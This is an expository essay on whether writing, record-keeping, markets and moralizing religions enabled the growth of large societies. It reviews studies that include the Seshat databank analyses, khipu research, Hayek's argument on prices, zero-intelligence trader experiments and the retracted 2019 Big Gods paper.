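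Critics thought Goody credited literacy with too much. In 1963 he and the literary historian Ian Watt linked the Greek alphabet to the rise of logic and democracy. But India and China had literate classes for many centuries and developed very different governments and ideas. In 1984 the anthropologist Brian Street objected that Goody treated literacy as having the same effects everywhere, when those effects depend on who learns to read and for what purpose. Goody later preferred the term "implications" of literacy to "consequences".

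Hammurabi's pillar supports the critics, because Babylonian court records hardly ever cite its rulings. Medieval England supports them too. The historian Michael Clanchy found that people there at first trusted sworn witnesses more than documents, with good reason, since monks forged many charters. Trust in documents grew along with the offices that issued and stored them. The king's writing office used less than 4 pounds of sealing wax a week in the 1220s and nearly 32 pounds by the late 1260s. Writing added to the power of the state only when courts and archives made documents hard to fake and risky to ignore.

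### Experiments on records and trust

*Recordkeeping Alters Economic History by Promoting Reciprocity* (Basu, Dickhaut and colleagues, 2009) tested in a laboratory whether records help people trade. In each round, an investor received 10 units of money for each partner and could send that partner any part of it. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the partner decided how much to return. If the investor sent all 10 units and the partner returned half of the resulting 30, each ended with 15. But a selfish partner would keep all 30, and an investor who expected this would send nothing.

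*Economic Decision-Making and Accounting Recordkeeping* (Miwa, 2012) reviews in detail an experiment in which some people played an investment game with one partner for ten rounds, while others played with five partners at once. In some sessions they could type notes on the screen, and in others they had to rely on memory. Of those who could take notes, 78 percent did so with five partners, compared with 50 percent with one. When notes were allowed in the five-partner games, investors distinguished more sharply between good and bad partners, partners more often returned half of what they received, and investors' earnings varied less in the last five rounds.

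This is direct evidence of cause and effect, because the experimenters decided who could take notes. Miwa then ran a small trial in which students had to keep proper accounts. The investors again responded more to their partners' past behaviour, but several other effects were too weak to distinguish from chance. The trial had only three sessions and didn't pay the students, so it is weak evidence either way.

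*An experimental analysis of the effect of recordkeeping over direct reciprocity* reports the opposite effect in pairs. Among 64 students, those who started keeping records partway through trusted each other less and returned less money. The paper suggests that the records felt like surveillance and weakened people's own wish to be fair. The two results are compatible if records help mainly when people have too many partners to remember. This would also fit North's view that small groups need fewer formal institutions. But a student's private notes are very different from a state's archive, which can be used against people who never agreed to it.

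### Did writing cause states?

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for the usual order of events in the Seshat databank, using nine measures of complexity for 285 societies in 30 regions. The measures mostly rise together, so one combined score captures 77 percent of the differences between societies. A second score, which captures another 6 percent, is higher the more writing, texts and money a society has for its size.

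At first, societies grew mainly in size. Beyond a point that Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, writing, texts and money developed faster than societies grew. Beyond a later Information Threshold, size again increased faster. Upper Egypt was near the first threshold around 3600 BCE and near the second around 2100 BCE. Japan's Kansai region crossed the second between 400 and 500 CE, and by 600 it had a national treasury and Chinese script. Its dominant clan greatly expanded its territory during those centuries. Shin and colleagues suggest that growth stalls when a society becomes too large for its records, and resumes once the records improve.

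The pattern may partly reflect the scoring. The scale for writing has a maximum, so a society that has reached it can keep growing in size but can't score any higher. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that such a ceiling could explain why the largest societies look so similar. They also identified the thresholds mainly by looking at graphs.

Opie and Atkinson, whose language tree also supported a link between grain and early states, compared writing with taxation and statehood. They had data on fewer societies for this part of their study:

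| Societies | Number | Number with writing |
|---|---|---|
| Raised taxes | 30 | 12 |
| Raised no taxes | 53 | 5 |
| States | 27 | 21 |
| Not states | 147 | 16 |

In Opie and Atkinson's model, societies with writing became states about eight times as readily as those without it, and states adopted writing about fifteen times as readily as other societies. States with writing did not lose it. The model therefore implies that writing and statehood encouraged each other. In the model, grain growing also came before taxes, and taxes before writing. But the link between grain and taxes became weak when Opie and Atkinson allowed for the founders of some language families having already grown grain. The model also gives societies without taxes no chance of adopting writing, although five societies in the table had writing without taxes.

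Borrowing is a larger problem. By Schmandt-Besserat's count, people invented writing independently only three times, in the Near East, China and Mesoamerica. Nearly all the literate societies in the sample must have borrowed it, often together with a religion or a foreign government, so we can learn little from them about why anyone invented it. Opie and Atkinson got similar results when they assumed that writing and states had appeared late in each of the ten largest language families, but that check doesn't separate borrowing from invention.

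In *Accounting Institutions Emerge Very Early in an Economy's Development*, Basu, Kirk and Waymire used the same worldwide sample and concluded that record-keeping comes early and encourages markets and hierarchies. This may be consistent with writing appearing later, because people can keep records with tokens or tallies long before they have a script.

Uruk fits this order. Tokens came first, then a city of perhaps 40,000 people with huge public buildings, and then writing. About 85 percent of the early tablets are administrative. The order is less clear in the other places that invented writing independently. The oldest substantial body of Chinese writing, from about 1250 BCE, is mostly questions that kings asked their ancestors and other spirits, and early Mesoamerican inscriptions are often about dates and rulers. Accounts on bamboo or bark paper could have rotted away, so we can't tell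 whether taxes came first there too. In Mesopotamia, at least, a complex government adopted writing and then used it to control more people and goods.

### The Inca empire

Inca officials had no script and kept their records on khipus, sets of knotted cords that hang from a main cord. The knots usually recorded numbers in base ten. To record 352, a keeper tied a knot with two turns near the bottom of a cord, five knots above it for the tens, and three knots higher up for the hundreds. The colours and arrangement of the cords probably showed what the numbers referred to. Some khipus don't follow the number system and may contain names or stories, but nobody can now read them.

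In 2005 the anthropologist Gary Urton and the mathematician Carrie Brezine studied a group of khipus from Puruchuco, near modern Lima, and found that the numbers on some added up to the numbers on others. Local keepers could apparently pass totals up to a higher official, or divide an order from above among smaller groups. Khipus could also remain useful after a government fell. The Huanca took their accounts of helping Pizarro from such cords more than twenty years after the events, and the Spanish court accepted the evidence.

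The Inca case is therefore strong evidence that a large state can do without writing, but not that it can do without records. In Shin and colleagues' sample, the Incas were the only society in the Americas to cross the Information Threshold, yet they scored very low for writing, texts and money. Shin and colleagues suggest that most American societies stayed too small to need writing because they lacked large pack animals. However, their sample leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs, and the low Inca score may undervalue khipus. The empire also lasted only about a century, so we can't tell whether khipus would have served a large state for a millennium.

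To tax and supply millions of people, a government needs numbers in standard units, each tied to a place, a type of goods and a date. Its officials must be able to understand records they did not make and combine them with others. The brewery tablet and the numerical khipus met most of these needs without preserving a full sentence. A full script also lets people learn laws, arguments and techniques from someone they have never met.

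### Printing

Printing contributed more to knowledge than to tax accounts, which need only a few copies. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, European presses had produced roughly 12 million books, more than twice as many as scribes copied by hand in the whole fifteenth century.

Printing also stopped errors from building up. If each scribe miscopies 1 percent of the numbers in an astronomical table and works from the previous scribe's copy, about 10 percent of the numbers will be wrong after ten copies. A printer who gets 1 percent of the numbers wrong repeats those mistakes in every copy, but readers in different cities can compare the same page and send in corrections. In 1979 the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that this stability helped make modern science possible. The historian Adrian Johns replied in 1998 that early printed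 books were often pirated and unreliable, and that printers and scholars had to work for generations to make them trustworthy.

The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that European cities with printing presses by 1500 grew about 60 percent faster over the next century than similar cities without them. Printers may have chosen cities that were already likely to grow, so Dittmar also used distance from Mainz, where the technology started, to predict which cities would get a press early, and the advantage remained. China had printed books by the 9th century and movable type by the 11th, but industrialisation began in Britain, so cheap copies alone were not enough to start it.

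## Can markets work out what no single person could?

Markets can coordinate millions of people who know almost nothing about one another. In some laboratory auctions, traders who choose their prices at random still obtain nearly all the possible gains from trade. This is some of the best evidence that an institution can do work that seems to need intelligence. But markets explain less of the growth in human power before 1800, when most families ate what they grew and bought little.

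### Dividing the work

In the first book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes a small workshop where ten men made pins. One drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on through about 18 operations. Together they could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not make 20 a day, so the ten men made at least 240 times as many pins as they would have made separately.

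Smith gave three reasons why dividing the work raises output, and none requires cleverer workers. Practice makes people faster. A blacksmith who had never made nails managed 200 or 300 a day, while boys who had done no other work could make more than 2,300. Workers also save the time otherwise lost moving between tasks, and someone who does one job all day is more likely to think of a machine for it. Smith's comparison of ten pin-makers with a lone worker exaggerates the effect of dividing the work, because the ten also had training and equipment that the lone worker lacked. Smith later worried that, although dividing the work raised output, a man who spent his life on a few simple operations would become "stupid and ignorant".

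A master could tell each man in the workshop what to do, so the workshop was not itself a market, but it needed one to sell so many pins. In the later chapter *That the Division of Labour is Limited*, Smith calculates that a specialist nail-maker would produce 300,000 nails a year, while customers in a remote part of the Scottish Highlands would not buy even 1,000. For the same reason, Highland farmers had to be their own butchers, bakers and brewers.

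Cheap transport makes the market larger. A ship with six or eight men could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as 50 wagons with 100 men and 400 horses. Smith therefore expected industry to develop first near navigable water, as in Egypt, Bengal and eastern China. The Incas are an exception, because they built an empire connected by mountain roads and used compulsory labour and storehouses to move most of the state's goods.

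In *Wealth of Nations*, Smith also denied that the division of labour was originally "the effect of any human wisdom". He thought it grew out of people's tendency to exchange things, without anyone foreseeing the result. This fits the decoupling reading, but his remark that nobody ever saw two dogs deliberately exchange bones fits the compounding reading just as well.

### What people learn from a price

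One master can direct ten pin-makers. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central authority could direct a whole economy as well as a market does:

1. Much useful knowledge is local and temporary. A shipper knows which vessel is about to leave half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle.
2. A central office can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.
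3. The people on the spot should therefore make the decisions.
4. To decide well, they also need to know how scarce their materials have become elsewhere.
5. They can learn this from prices, without knowing why anything has become scarce.

In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin. Buyers don't need to know which happened, because the price rises either way and gives them a reason to use less.

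Suppose three factories each use 10 tonnes of tin, and the supply falls by 10 tonnes. Replacing a kilogram of tin would cost the can-maker £2, the toy-maker £5 and the instrument-maker £20. As the price of tin rises, the can-maker switches first, and replacing its 10 tonnes costs £20,000. If an official instead cut every factory's ration by a third, the average cost would be £9 a kilogram, or £90,000 in total. An official who knew all three costs could do as well as the market, but only the factories know them, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

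Prices reflect what people can pay as well as what they need. In a famine, merchants may ship grain away from the hungriest district because people there have no money.

### Could a planner do the same?

Hayek was answering the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had argued in the 1930s that a socialist state could use prices too. In Lange's scheme, the state owns the factories and a planning board sets the prices. Managers choose the cheapest way to produce at those prices. The board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up. Hayek thought the board would react too slowly and would have to treat different goods as the same.

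In the 1960s Lange replied that a computer could solve the necessary equations in less than a second. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have since developed this argument in *Information and Economics: A Critique of Hayek*.

The arithmetic for a simple plan is now easy. Suppose an economy has 10 million products, each made from 100 others, so there are a billion input figures. To calculate how much of everything a plan requires, a computer adds up the inputs for the final goods, then the inputs for those inputs, and so on. Each round takes about 2 billion operations, so 50 rounds take 100 billion. A laptop that performs 10 billion operations a second would finish in ten seconds. Choosing the best of several production methods for every product is much harder.

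Getting the billion figures right is harder. Some become outdated whenever a machine breaks or a supplier finds a better method. People may also have reasons to misreport them. Soviet managers often hid how much their factories could produce, because a good year led to a higher target the next year.

Modern companies collect much better data than Soviet planners had. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued in 2019 that Walmart and Amazon already plan on the scale of a national economy. But these companies buy from suppliers at market prices, and a competitor can take their customers if they plan badly. Computers have largely overcome the objection that planners can't do the calculations, but only part of Hayek's objection about knowledge.

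A planned economy can still be powerful. The Soviet Union industrialised within a generation, did much to defeat Germany and built nuclear weapons, although its people suffered enormously in the process. An army needs large quantities of a few known things, so a planner can equip it without knowing what millions of households want.

### Markets in the laboratory

Economists can test how well a market works by privately telling each buyer what an item is worth to them and each seller what it costs them. Suppose four buyers value it at $10, $8, $6 and $4, while four sellers have costs of $3, $5, $7 and $9. At any price between $6 and $7, which economists call the competitive price, two buyers and two sellers want to trade. Their trades produce a total gain of ($10 − $3) + ($8 − $5) = $10, the largest possible.

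If the $6 buyer buys first, from the $3 seller, the $10 buyer may then buy from the $5 seller and the $8 buyer from the $7 seller. The total gain is $3 + $5 + $1 = $9, or 90 percent of the possible gain. This percentage is the market's allocative efficiency. It doesn't depend on prices, which only determine how each buyer and seller split their gain.

In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin let people bargain in pairs as they met. Prices varied widely and the traders missed some of the possible gains, according to Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Vernon Smith tried a double auction instead. Any buyer could call out a bid, any seller could call out an offer, and everyone could hear and accept them. Each experiment had only about 12 to 25 traders, who each knew only their own value or cost.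 Prices still settled quickly near the competitive level, according to Snashall and Cliff's *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019).

In the late 1980s the economist Shyam Sunder ran a similar auction with students at Carnegie Mellon University. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) reports that six buyers and six sellers soon traded in the low $80s, while theory predicted prices of $82 to $86. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to enter one as well.

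Sunder and a colleague, Dan Gode, wrote a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not learn. Twelve copies obtained about 99 percent of the possible gains, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and found none. They concluded in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction.

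The random programs do well because a buyer who values the item at $30 can never bid more than $30, while one who values it at $150 often will. The auction accepts higher bids first, so the item usually goes to someone who values it highly. Even when it doesn't, the winner often values it nearly as much, so little is lost. Traders also get many chances to bid. Sunder gives figures for a simplified market with a single worthwhile trade and many unsuitable traders who could get in the way. In that market, random bidding achieves on average at least 81 percent of the possible gain, or at least 50 percent if the auction stops after one round.

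Small changes to a market's rules can matter. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's result but finds that it depends crucially on an overlooked assumption that each trade cancels all other bids and offers, so everyone has to quote again.

### What random traders get wrong

Gode and Sunder also claimed that the random programs' prices approached the competitive price. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price could be far from the competitive price when supply and demand were not symmetrical.

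Suppose an item costs every seller $50 and is worth $150 to every buyer, and there are more sellers than buyers. The competitive price is $50, because any seller without a buyer would undercut the others. But if sellers ask random prices from $50 to $200 and buyers bid random prices from zero to $150, with both sides quoting equally often, the average price is $100. Every buyer still gets an item, so the market achieves all the possible gains, but the sellers take half of them instead of competing their profits away, as intelligent sellers would.

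Cliff and Bruten accepted that the auction's rules were important for efficiency, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009). In *Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets* (2008), Othman later found an error in their calculation of likely trade prices, but agreed that average prices could differ sharply from the competitive one. The dispute is partly about words. The keenest traders tend to buy or sell early and leave, so prices late in a round are often close to the competitive level even if earlier ones were not, but the process starts over in the next round. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the random programs' prices varied about five times as much as those of human traders.

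Gjerstad and Shachat also object to the name "zero intelligence". Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a budget limit that the market imposes. But a real buyer may have $500 to spend on something worth only $100 to them, and no auctioneer can know what it is worth to them. So the random programs had one sensible habit, refusing bad deals, and programs without it traded chaotically. The experimenters also gave them the value of each item, which real traders have to work out for themselves.

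The experiments still show that good rules can replace much of the skill that economists once thought traders needed. Skill has more effect on who makes the money. A clever trader may add little to the total gains and still take a larger share of them. In 2001 IBM researchers found that two kinds of learning program beat human traders, and Cliff (2021), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, links this result to the rise of automated trading in real markets.

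### Where markets fail

The same auction can produce badly wrong prices when people buy things to resell. In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published experiments with an asset that paid an average of 24 cents in each of 15 rounds and then became worthless. It was worth about $3.60 at the start and 24 cents in the last round, and the traders had the information to work this out. Prices often rose far above its value and then crashed. Bubbles were much rarer when the same people had traded together twice before, so the traders' experience mattered as well as the rules.

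Markets also work badly without competition. Suppose ten buyers value an item at $10, $9, $8 and so on down to $1, and the only seller can make each one for $1. The seller earns the most by charging $6, which brings five sales and a profit of $25. Four other buyers would pay more than the item costs to make, but they go without.

Sometimes there is no market. Nobody owns the air over a city, so a factory pays nothing for filling it with smoke. An army or a dyke protects people whether or not they have helped pay for it, so few would pay voluntarily.

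Basic research has the same problem, and this matters more for the growth of human power. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, as in Kremer's model, so inventors find it hard to charge for their ideas. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948. A market left to itself will therefore support too little research, especially research with no product to sell. Governments, universities and wealthy patrons have paid for much of it.

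### Markets before industry

Long-distance markets are nearly as old as writing. Around 1900 BCE, merchants from Assur, in what is now northern Iraq, took tin by donkey to Kanesh, about 1,000 kilometres away in modern Turkey. Smiths there needed it to make bronze, and it sold for roughly twice its price in Assur. Thousands of the merchants' letters, written on clay tablets, describe changing prices and a constant search for profit. This evidence contradicts the economic historian Karl Polanyi's 1957 argument that the merchants traded at fixed official prices.

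Most people had much less to do with markets. If 85 families in every 100 farm and everyone eats about the same amount, farming families eat 85 percent of the food. At most 15 percent can go to other families, and landlords and tax collectors take some of that. Farmers also trade with one another, but a family that can't count on buying grain has to grow most of its own. World population grew about 200-fold between the early Holocene and 1750, and most of the added people lived in families like these. Better crops and more farmland explain more of that growth than prices do.

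Markets probably mattered more than one would guess from the quantity of goods traded. Few places had both copper and tin, so most Bronze Age armies depended on trade for their weapons. Merchants also carried crops, techniques and news over long distances. Turchin and colleagues found that markets and money added little to their predictions of social complexity, but did not measure how fast ideas spread.

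Markets alone can't explain why growth became so much faster after 1800. The merchants of Assur already had prices, credit and business partnerships nearly four thousand years ago, though secure property rights may have made markets more productive by 1800.

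## Did moralizing religions make large societies possible?

Belief in gods who punish wrongdoing probably did not make the first large states possible, although it may have helped later empires hold together. No one can date such beliefs well enough to be sure, because people without writing left almost no record of what they thought their gods cared about.

A merchant can learn from a price what tin is worth, but not whether a stranger who takes the money will deliver the tin. Courts punish only the cheats they catch, and many early societies had no courts. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues think religion helped strangers cooperate, because people believed that powerful gods watched them and punished them for wronging one another. According to this hypothesis, often called the Big Gods hypothesis, groups with such beliefs then grew and spread at the expense of others.

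### How a watching god could help

The hypothesis has several steps:

1. People constantly guess what others are thinking, so they easily imagine minds without bodies. Belief in gods and spirits arises almost everywhere as a by-product of this habit.
2. People behave better when they think someone is watching.
3. A god who sees everything can therefore deter cheating that no human would detect. McKay and Whitehouse, in *Religion and Morality*, describe this idea as an "eye in the sky".
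4. Two strangers who fear the same god have a reason to trust each other.
5. Believers fast, make sacrifices and give up pleasures. These acts are costly to fake, so they persuade children and neighbours that the belief is sincere.
6. Groups that cooperate better win more wars, raise more children or attract more converts, and their beliefs spread with them.

Suppose a trader could keep £10 that belongs to a stranger. If there is a 1 in 20 chance of getting caught and fined £50, the expected penalty is £2.50, so cheating pays. But if the trader also believes there is a 1 in 4 chance that a god will punish the theft with an illness as bad as losing £40, even if no official finds out, the expected penalty rises to £12.50 and honesty is the better choice.

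The trader would do even better by pretending to believe and cheating anyway. Honest believers give up the gains from cheating, which benefits everyone around them, so the belief cannot survive without the last two steps.

Nineteenth-century American communes offer some support for the sixth step. Norenzayan and the psychologist Azim Shariff discussed 200 of them in a review that Bownds (2008) excerpts in *Evolution of Religious Prosociality*. They wrote that religious communes were about four times as likely as secular ones to survive each year. They presumably meant that secular communes were four times as likely to break up each year, since most communes survive most years. If the yearly risks were 12 and 3 percent, for example, about 8 percent of secular communes and 54 percent of religious ones would last 20 years.

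In 2003 Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler found that religious communes lasted longer if they imposed more demanding rules, such as restrictions on food and dress. But members of a commune know one another, so they hardly need a god to watch them. The finding therefore fits the fifth step better than the third.

Norenzayan accepts that institutions other than religion can also produce large-scale cooperation, so the Inca empire or an atheist state does not refute his hypothesis. The hypothesis does imply that, on average, societies should have grown more after moralizing gods appeared than they would have without them.

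### The 2019 paper and its retraction

Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, tested this with data from the Seshat historical databank on 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They counted both creator gods who enforce morality and impersonal forces such as karma. The earliest case was Egypt, where by about 2800 BCE people believed that supernatural powers enforced *maat*, or order. Mesopotamia followed around 2200 BCE and China around 1000 BCE.

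Twelve regions had data on social complexity from both before and after moralizing gods appeared. Complexity rose more than five times as fast before the gods appeared as it did afterwards. In ten of the twelve regions, the gods appeared within a century of the point at which societies typically had about a million people. Regular, standardised rituals appeared 1,100 years before the gods on average, so Whitehouse and colleagues suggested that the way people worshipped mattered more than which gods they worshipped. But they found no conclusive evidence that the rituals made societies grow faster.

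Even with perfect dates, this would be a weak test. A society that has just grown from villages into an empire can't keep growing at the same rate, so its growth would probably slow whether or not its gods helped. A useful test would compare societies that had moralizing gods with similar societies that lacked them.

The dates had serious flaws. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 490 of the 801 observations in the analysis, or 61 percent, had originally been marked "unknown". The code had changed all of them to "absent", and the original paper did not mention this. Across the twelve regions, only one observation before the gods' first appearance recorded a known absence, and historians disputed it.

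Most of the unknown cases were small societies without writing. For a belief to enter the databank, someone had to write it down, the text had to survive, and a researcher had to find it. Each requirement can make the first recorded date later than the true one. In the 2019 data, for example, the first record of the gods in Hawaii dates from when Europeans arrived and described them.

Beheim and colleagues then moved every first appearance of the gods one century earlier, the smallest step in the data. This reversed the result, with complexity rising almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. When they left out the unknown cases and fitted a new model, they estimated that the gods probably appeared about 960 years before the first record.

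One of the original researchers objected in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that conquerors from already complex societies had brought moralizing gods to many regions. Moving the date of such a god back puts it in the region before the empire that brought it. The objection is reasonable, but Beheim and colleagues got a similar reversal in the six regions where the gods did not arrive through conquest or missionaries. The finding is not secure either way, because it depends on dating prehistoric beliefs to the right century.

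Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. According to Retraction Watch, they did so after their own reanalysis had weakened its conclusions.

### What the corrected analysis found

The same group then recoded the data and published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021). It again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods. A companion study, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021), examined why moralizing religions arose as well as when.

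Turchin and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a score based on seven features. These include whether the gods care mainly about how people treat each other, whether punishment is certain, whether it falls on the culprit alone, and whether rulers are liable too. A religion with all seven features scores 1, and each missing feature halves the score, so a religion with four features scores 0.125.

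In 19 regions, the move to strongly moralizing religion came on average about 300 years after societies passed roughly 200,000 people. Turchin and colleagues also found that the religion score in one century did not predict complexity in the next, nor did complexity predict religion. Military technology, cavalry and productive farming predicted both, which would explain why large societies and moralizing gods often occur together.

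They also repeated the test using any trace of supernatural moral punishment. This moved its first appearance back by about 1,000 years on average, but such punishment still did not predict growth. This check addresses much of the original criticism because it does not depend on when a religion became strongly moral.

| Analysis | Treatment of unknown beliefs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 2019 | Counted as absent | Complexity rose five times faster before the gods |
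| Beheim and colleagues, first test | Gods dated one century earlier | Complexity rose almost twice as fast after the gods |
| Beheim and colleagues, second test | Left out | Gods probably arrived about 960 years before the first record |
| Turchin and colleagues, 2021 | Experts inferred absence or presence where they could | Gods came about 300 years after the rise, with no effect on it |

In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Lightner, Bendixen and Purzycki (2022) argue that problems with the data, analysis and causal reasoning still make it impossible to test the hypothesis in this way. They especially object to the many cases that the databank now records as "inferred absent".

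In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) reply that specialists wrote a justification for each inference, and that the databank records some moral punishment in several small societies without writing. For the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BCE, they inferred that the gods punished oath-breakers, because peoples who spoke related languages used similar oaths. They also inferred that morality was not the gods' main concern, because no known pre-Christian religion in Europe had gods who were mainly concerned with it.

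An expert's inference is better than automatically recording a zero, but projecting later religions back over three thousand years can't produce dates accurate to a century or two. The other dispute is about method. Turchin and colleagues argue that if complexity rises first, moralizing gods can't have caused the rise. This is correct if the dates are right, but if the dates for moralizing gods are systematically too late, the statistical test will reproduce the error.

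### Gods in small societies

Recent fieldwork seems to worsen the dating problem. The anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues asked people in 15 societies about 28 gods and spirits. People tended to think that even minor local spirits punished theft, murder and deceit. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, held this view of two of their deities, with no sign that they had learned it directly from missionaries. *Morality and the Gods* (Purzycki 2025) concludes that links between religion and morality are common around the world.

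If so, moralizing gods may be much older than the databank implies. But the simple form of the Big Gods hypothesis would still fail, because something present in nearly all societies can't by itself explain why only some became empires, just as an unchanged brain can't. The hypothesis would have to rely on differences in the gods' powers, such as whether they could see beyond the village.

The peoples of the Pacific and island South-East Asia provide another test. In 2015 Joseph Watts and colleagues placed 96 Austronesian cultures on a family tree of their languages and estimated which traits had appeared first. Belief in supernatural punishment of some kind tended to come before political complexity and seemed to promote it, while belief in a supreme moral god tended to come afterwards. The finding about punishment is the best historical evidence that religion had an effect, but it concerns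 chiefdoms much smaller than Rome or China. The study also classed each society only as more or less complex, and the estimated order depends on the assumptions behind the tree.

### The coin game

Norenzayan, Henrich, Purzycki and others have tested the psychological part of the hypothesis directly. In 2013 they studied 591 people in eight populations, including Hadza foragers, Siberian herders and villagers in Fiji, Vanuatu, Mauritius and Brazil. They released the data in *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project*, and Purzycki and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2016.

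Each player sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. In one version, coins in the first cup went to the player, and coins in the second went to an unknown person of the same religion who lived far away. In another, coins in the first cup went to a fellow believer nearby instead. For each coin, the player silently chose a cup and rolled the die. The player was supposed to put the coin in the chosen cup if the die showed one colour, and in the other cup if it showed the other colour.

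Only the player knew which cup they had chosen, so cheating was easy and safe. Honest players put an average of 15 coins in each cup, but by chance the distant person would get between 10 and 20 coins about 96 percent of the time. So the researchers couldn't identify any individual cheat, but they could detect a bias across hundreds of players.

People who thought their god knew and punished more gave more coins to distant fellow believers. Martin Lang and colleagues extended the study in 2019 to 2,228 people in 15 populations and added a game in which players simply divided ten coins. The total at stake was about a day's wage. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) describes the association between these beliefs and giving as small but robust.

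Bendixen and colleagues then tested whether it mattered what the gods punished. They had asked people to list what angered their god, and they calculated the proportion of moral offences in each list. Across more than 1,000 players in each game, people who listed a higher proportion of moral offences did not reliably play more fairly. Fear of a watchful god may therefore encourage people to follow rules even if they don't think the god especially cares about morality.

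The games also can't show that belief caused the fairness, since nobody assigned the players their beliefs. Experiments that instead remind people of religion have had mixed results. In 2007 Shariff and Norenzayan found that people gave more money to a stranger after unscrambling sentences containing words such as "divine". Words such as "police" and "jury" had about the same effect. A preregistered replication in 2015 found no effect of the religious words on giving. Among the Ik of Uganda, however, reminding people of supernatural punishment made them give more to a needy stranger.

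Even if the effect is reliable, building a state takes much more. The players only had to follow a rule or share some coins with someone who would never ask for anything else. A state has to make people pay taxes every year, obey officials they dislike and sometimes risk their lives. It also has to rule people who worship other gods, and in Lang and colleagues' study the treatment of outsiders varied from place to place. The result is more relevant to long-distance trade, where a small rise in honesty can save the cost of checking thousands of deals.

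### The Church's marriage bans

Henrich has proposed that Christianity changed Europe mainly through its rules on marriage. From about the 6th century, the Western Church (later the Roman Catholic Church) increasingly forbade people to marry their relatives. By the 11th century the ban reached sixth cousins. If every couple had two children who survived and married, each person would have 4 first cousins, 16 second cousins and so on up to 4,096 sixth cousins. The ban would then cover 5,460 cousins, half of them of the opposite sex. In 1215 the Church reduced the ban to third cousins.

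When cousins marry, families keep land and loyalty within the group. Henrich argues that bans on cousin marriage gradually broke up these groups and left people in small households. They had to find partners, work and protection among strangers, so they joined guilds, towns, monasteries and universities. Over generations they became more individualistic and more willing to trust people outside the family. This would be a change in how people learned to think and behave, not in inborn cognition.

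Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad, Jonathan Beauchamp and Henrich tested the idea in *Science* in 2019 with 24 psychological measures. Countries that had spent more centuries under the Western Church had weaker kin ties, and their people scored higher on individualism and trust in strangers. The pattern also held between regions of Europe. Within Italy, people donated less blood in provinces where cousin marriage had been more common. Adult children of immigrants differed according to their parents' background even when they had grown up in the same European country, so present-day laws and incomes can't fully explain the differences.

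Historians and economists have raised several objections. The widest bans must have been hard to enforce, since nobody could trace thousands of distant cousins, and rich families could obtain exemptions. Kin groups in north-western Europe may already have been weak when the Church arrived, in which case the bans fitted local habits more than they changed them. The regions longest under the Church also had other things in common, including the Frankish empire and the manorial system, under which peasants worked a lord's land.

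Neighbouring regions also resemble each other in many ways, so statistical tests should not treat them as independent cases. The economist Morgan Kelly showed in 2019 that studies linking the distant past to modern outcomes often greatly overstate the certainty of their results for this reason. Schulz and colleagues allowed for many alternative causes, and their comparisons within countries are harder to dismiss than those between countries. Still, their evidence that kinship is correlated with psychology is stronger than their evidence that the Church was responsible for both.

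The link to power is even weaker. Japan became a great power within a few decades of 1868, although marriages between cousins were still common there. Henrich replies that Japan copied institutions that had first developed in the West, but this implies that a society can use them without a thousand years of bans on cousin marriage.

### How much of the growth was due to religion?

More than half of the doublings in world population since the early Holocene happened before Christ. In most of the regions that Turchin and colleagues studied, strongly moralizing religion arrived only later. Farming explains far more of this early growth than moralizing religion does. Temples organised labour and distributed food in cities such as Uruk, but they could do this without belief in a god who cared how strangers treated each other.

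The timing of later growth doesn't fit well either. Most Europeans became Christian between about 300 and 1000 CE, yet by Morris's estimates Western war-making capacity was hardly greater in 1500 than under Augustus. It rose rapidly only after moralizing religions had dominated most of Eurasia for centuries.

Religion probably had more influence on which groups prevailed. In the 7th century Islam united Arab tribes that had often fought one another, and within about a hundred years their armies controlled land from Spain to the Indus. The weakness of the neighbouring empires made this possible, but divided tribes could hardly have exploited it. Much of this expansion transferred power from some peoples to others, although the new empire also spread crops, papermaking and mathematics.

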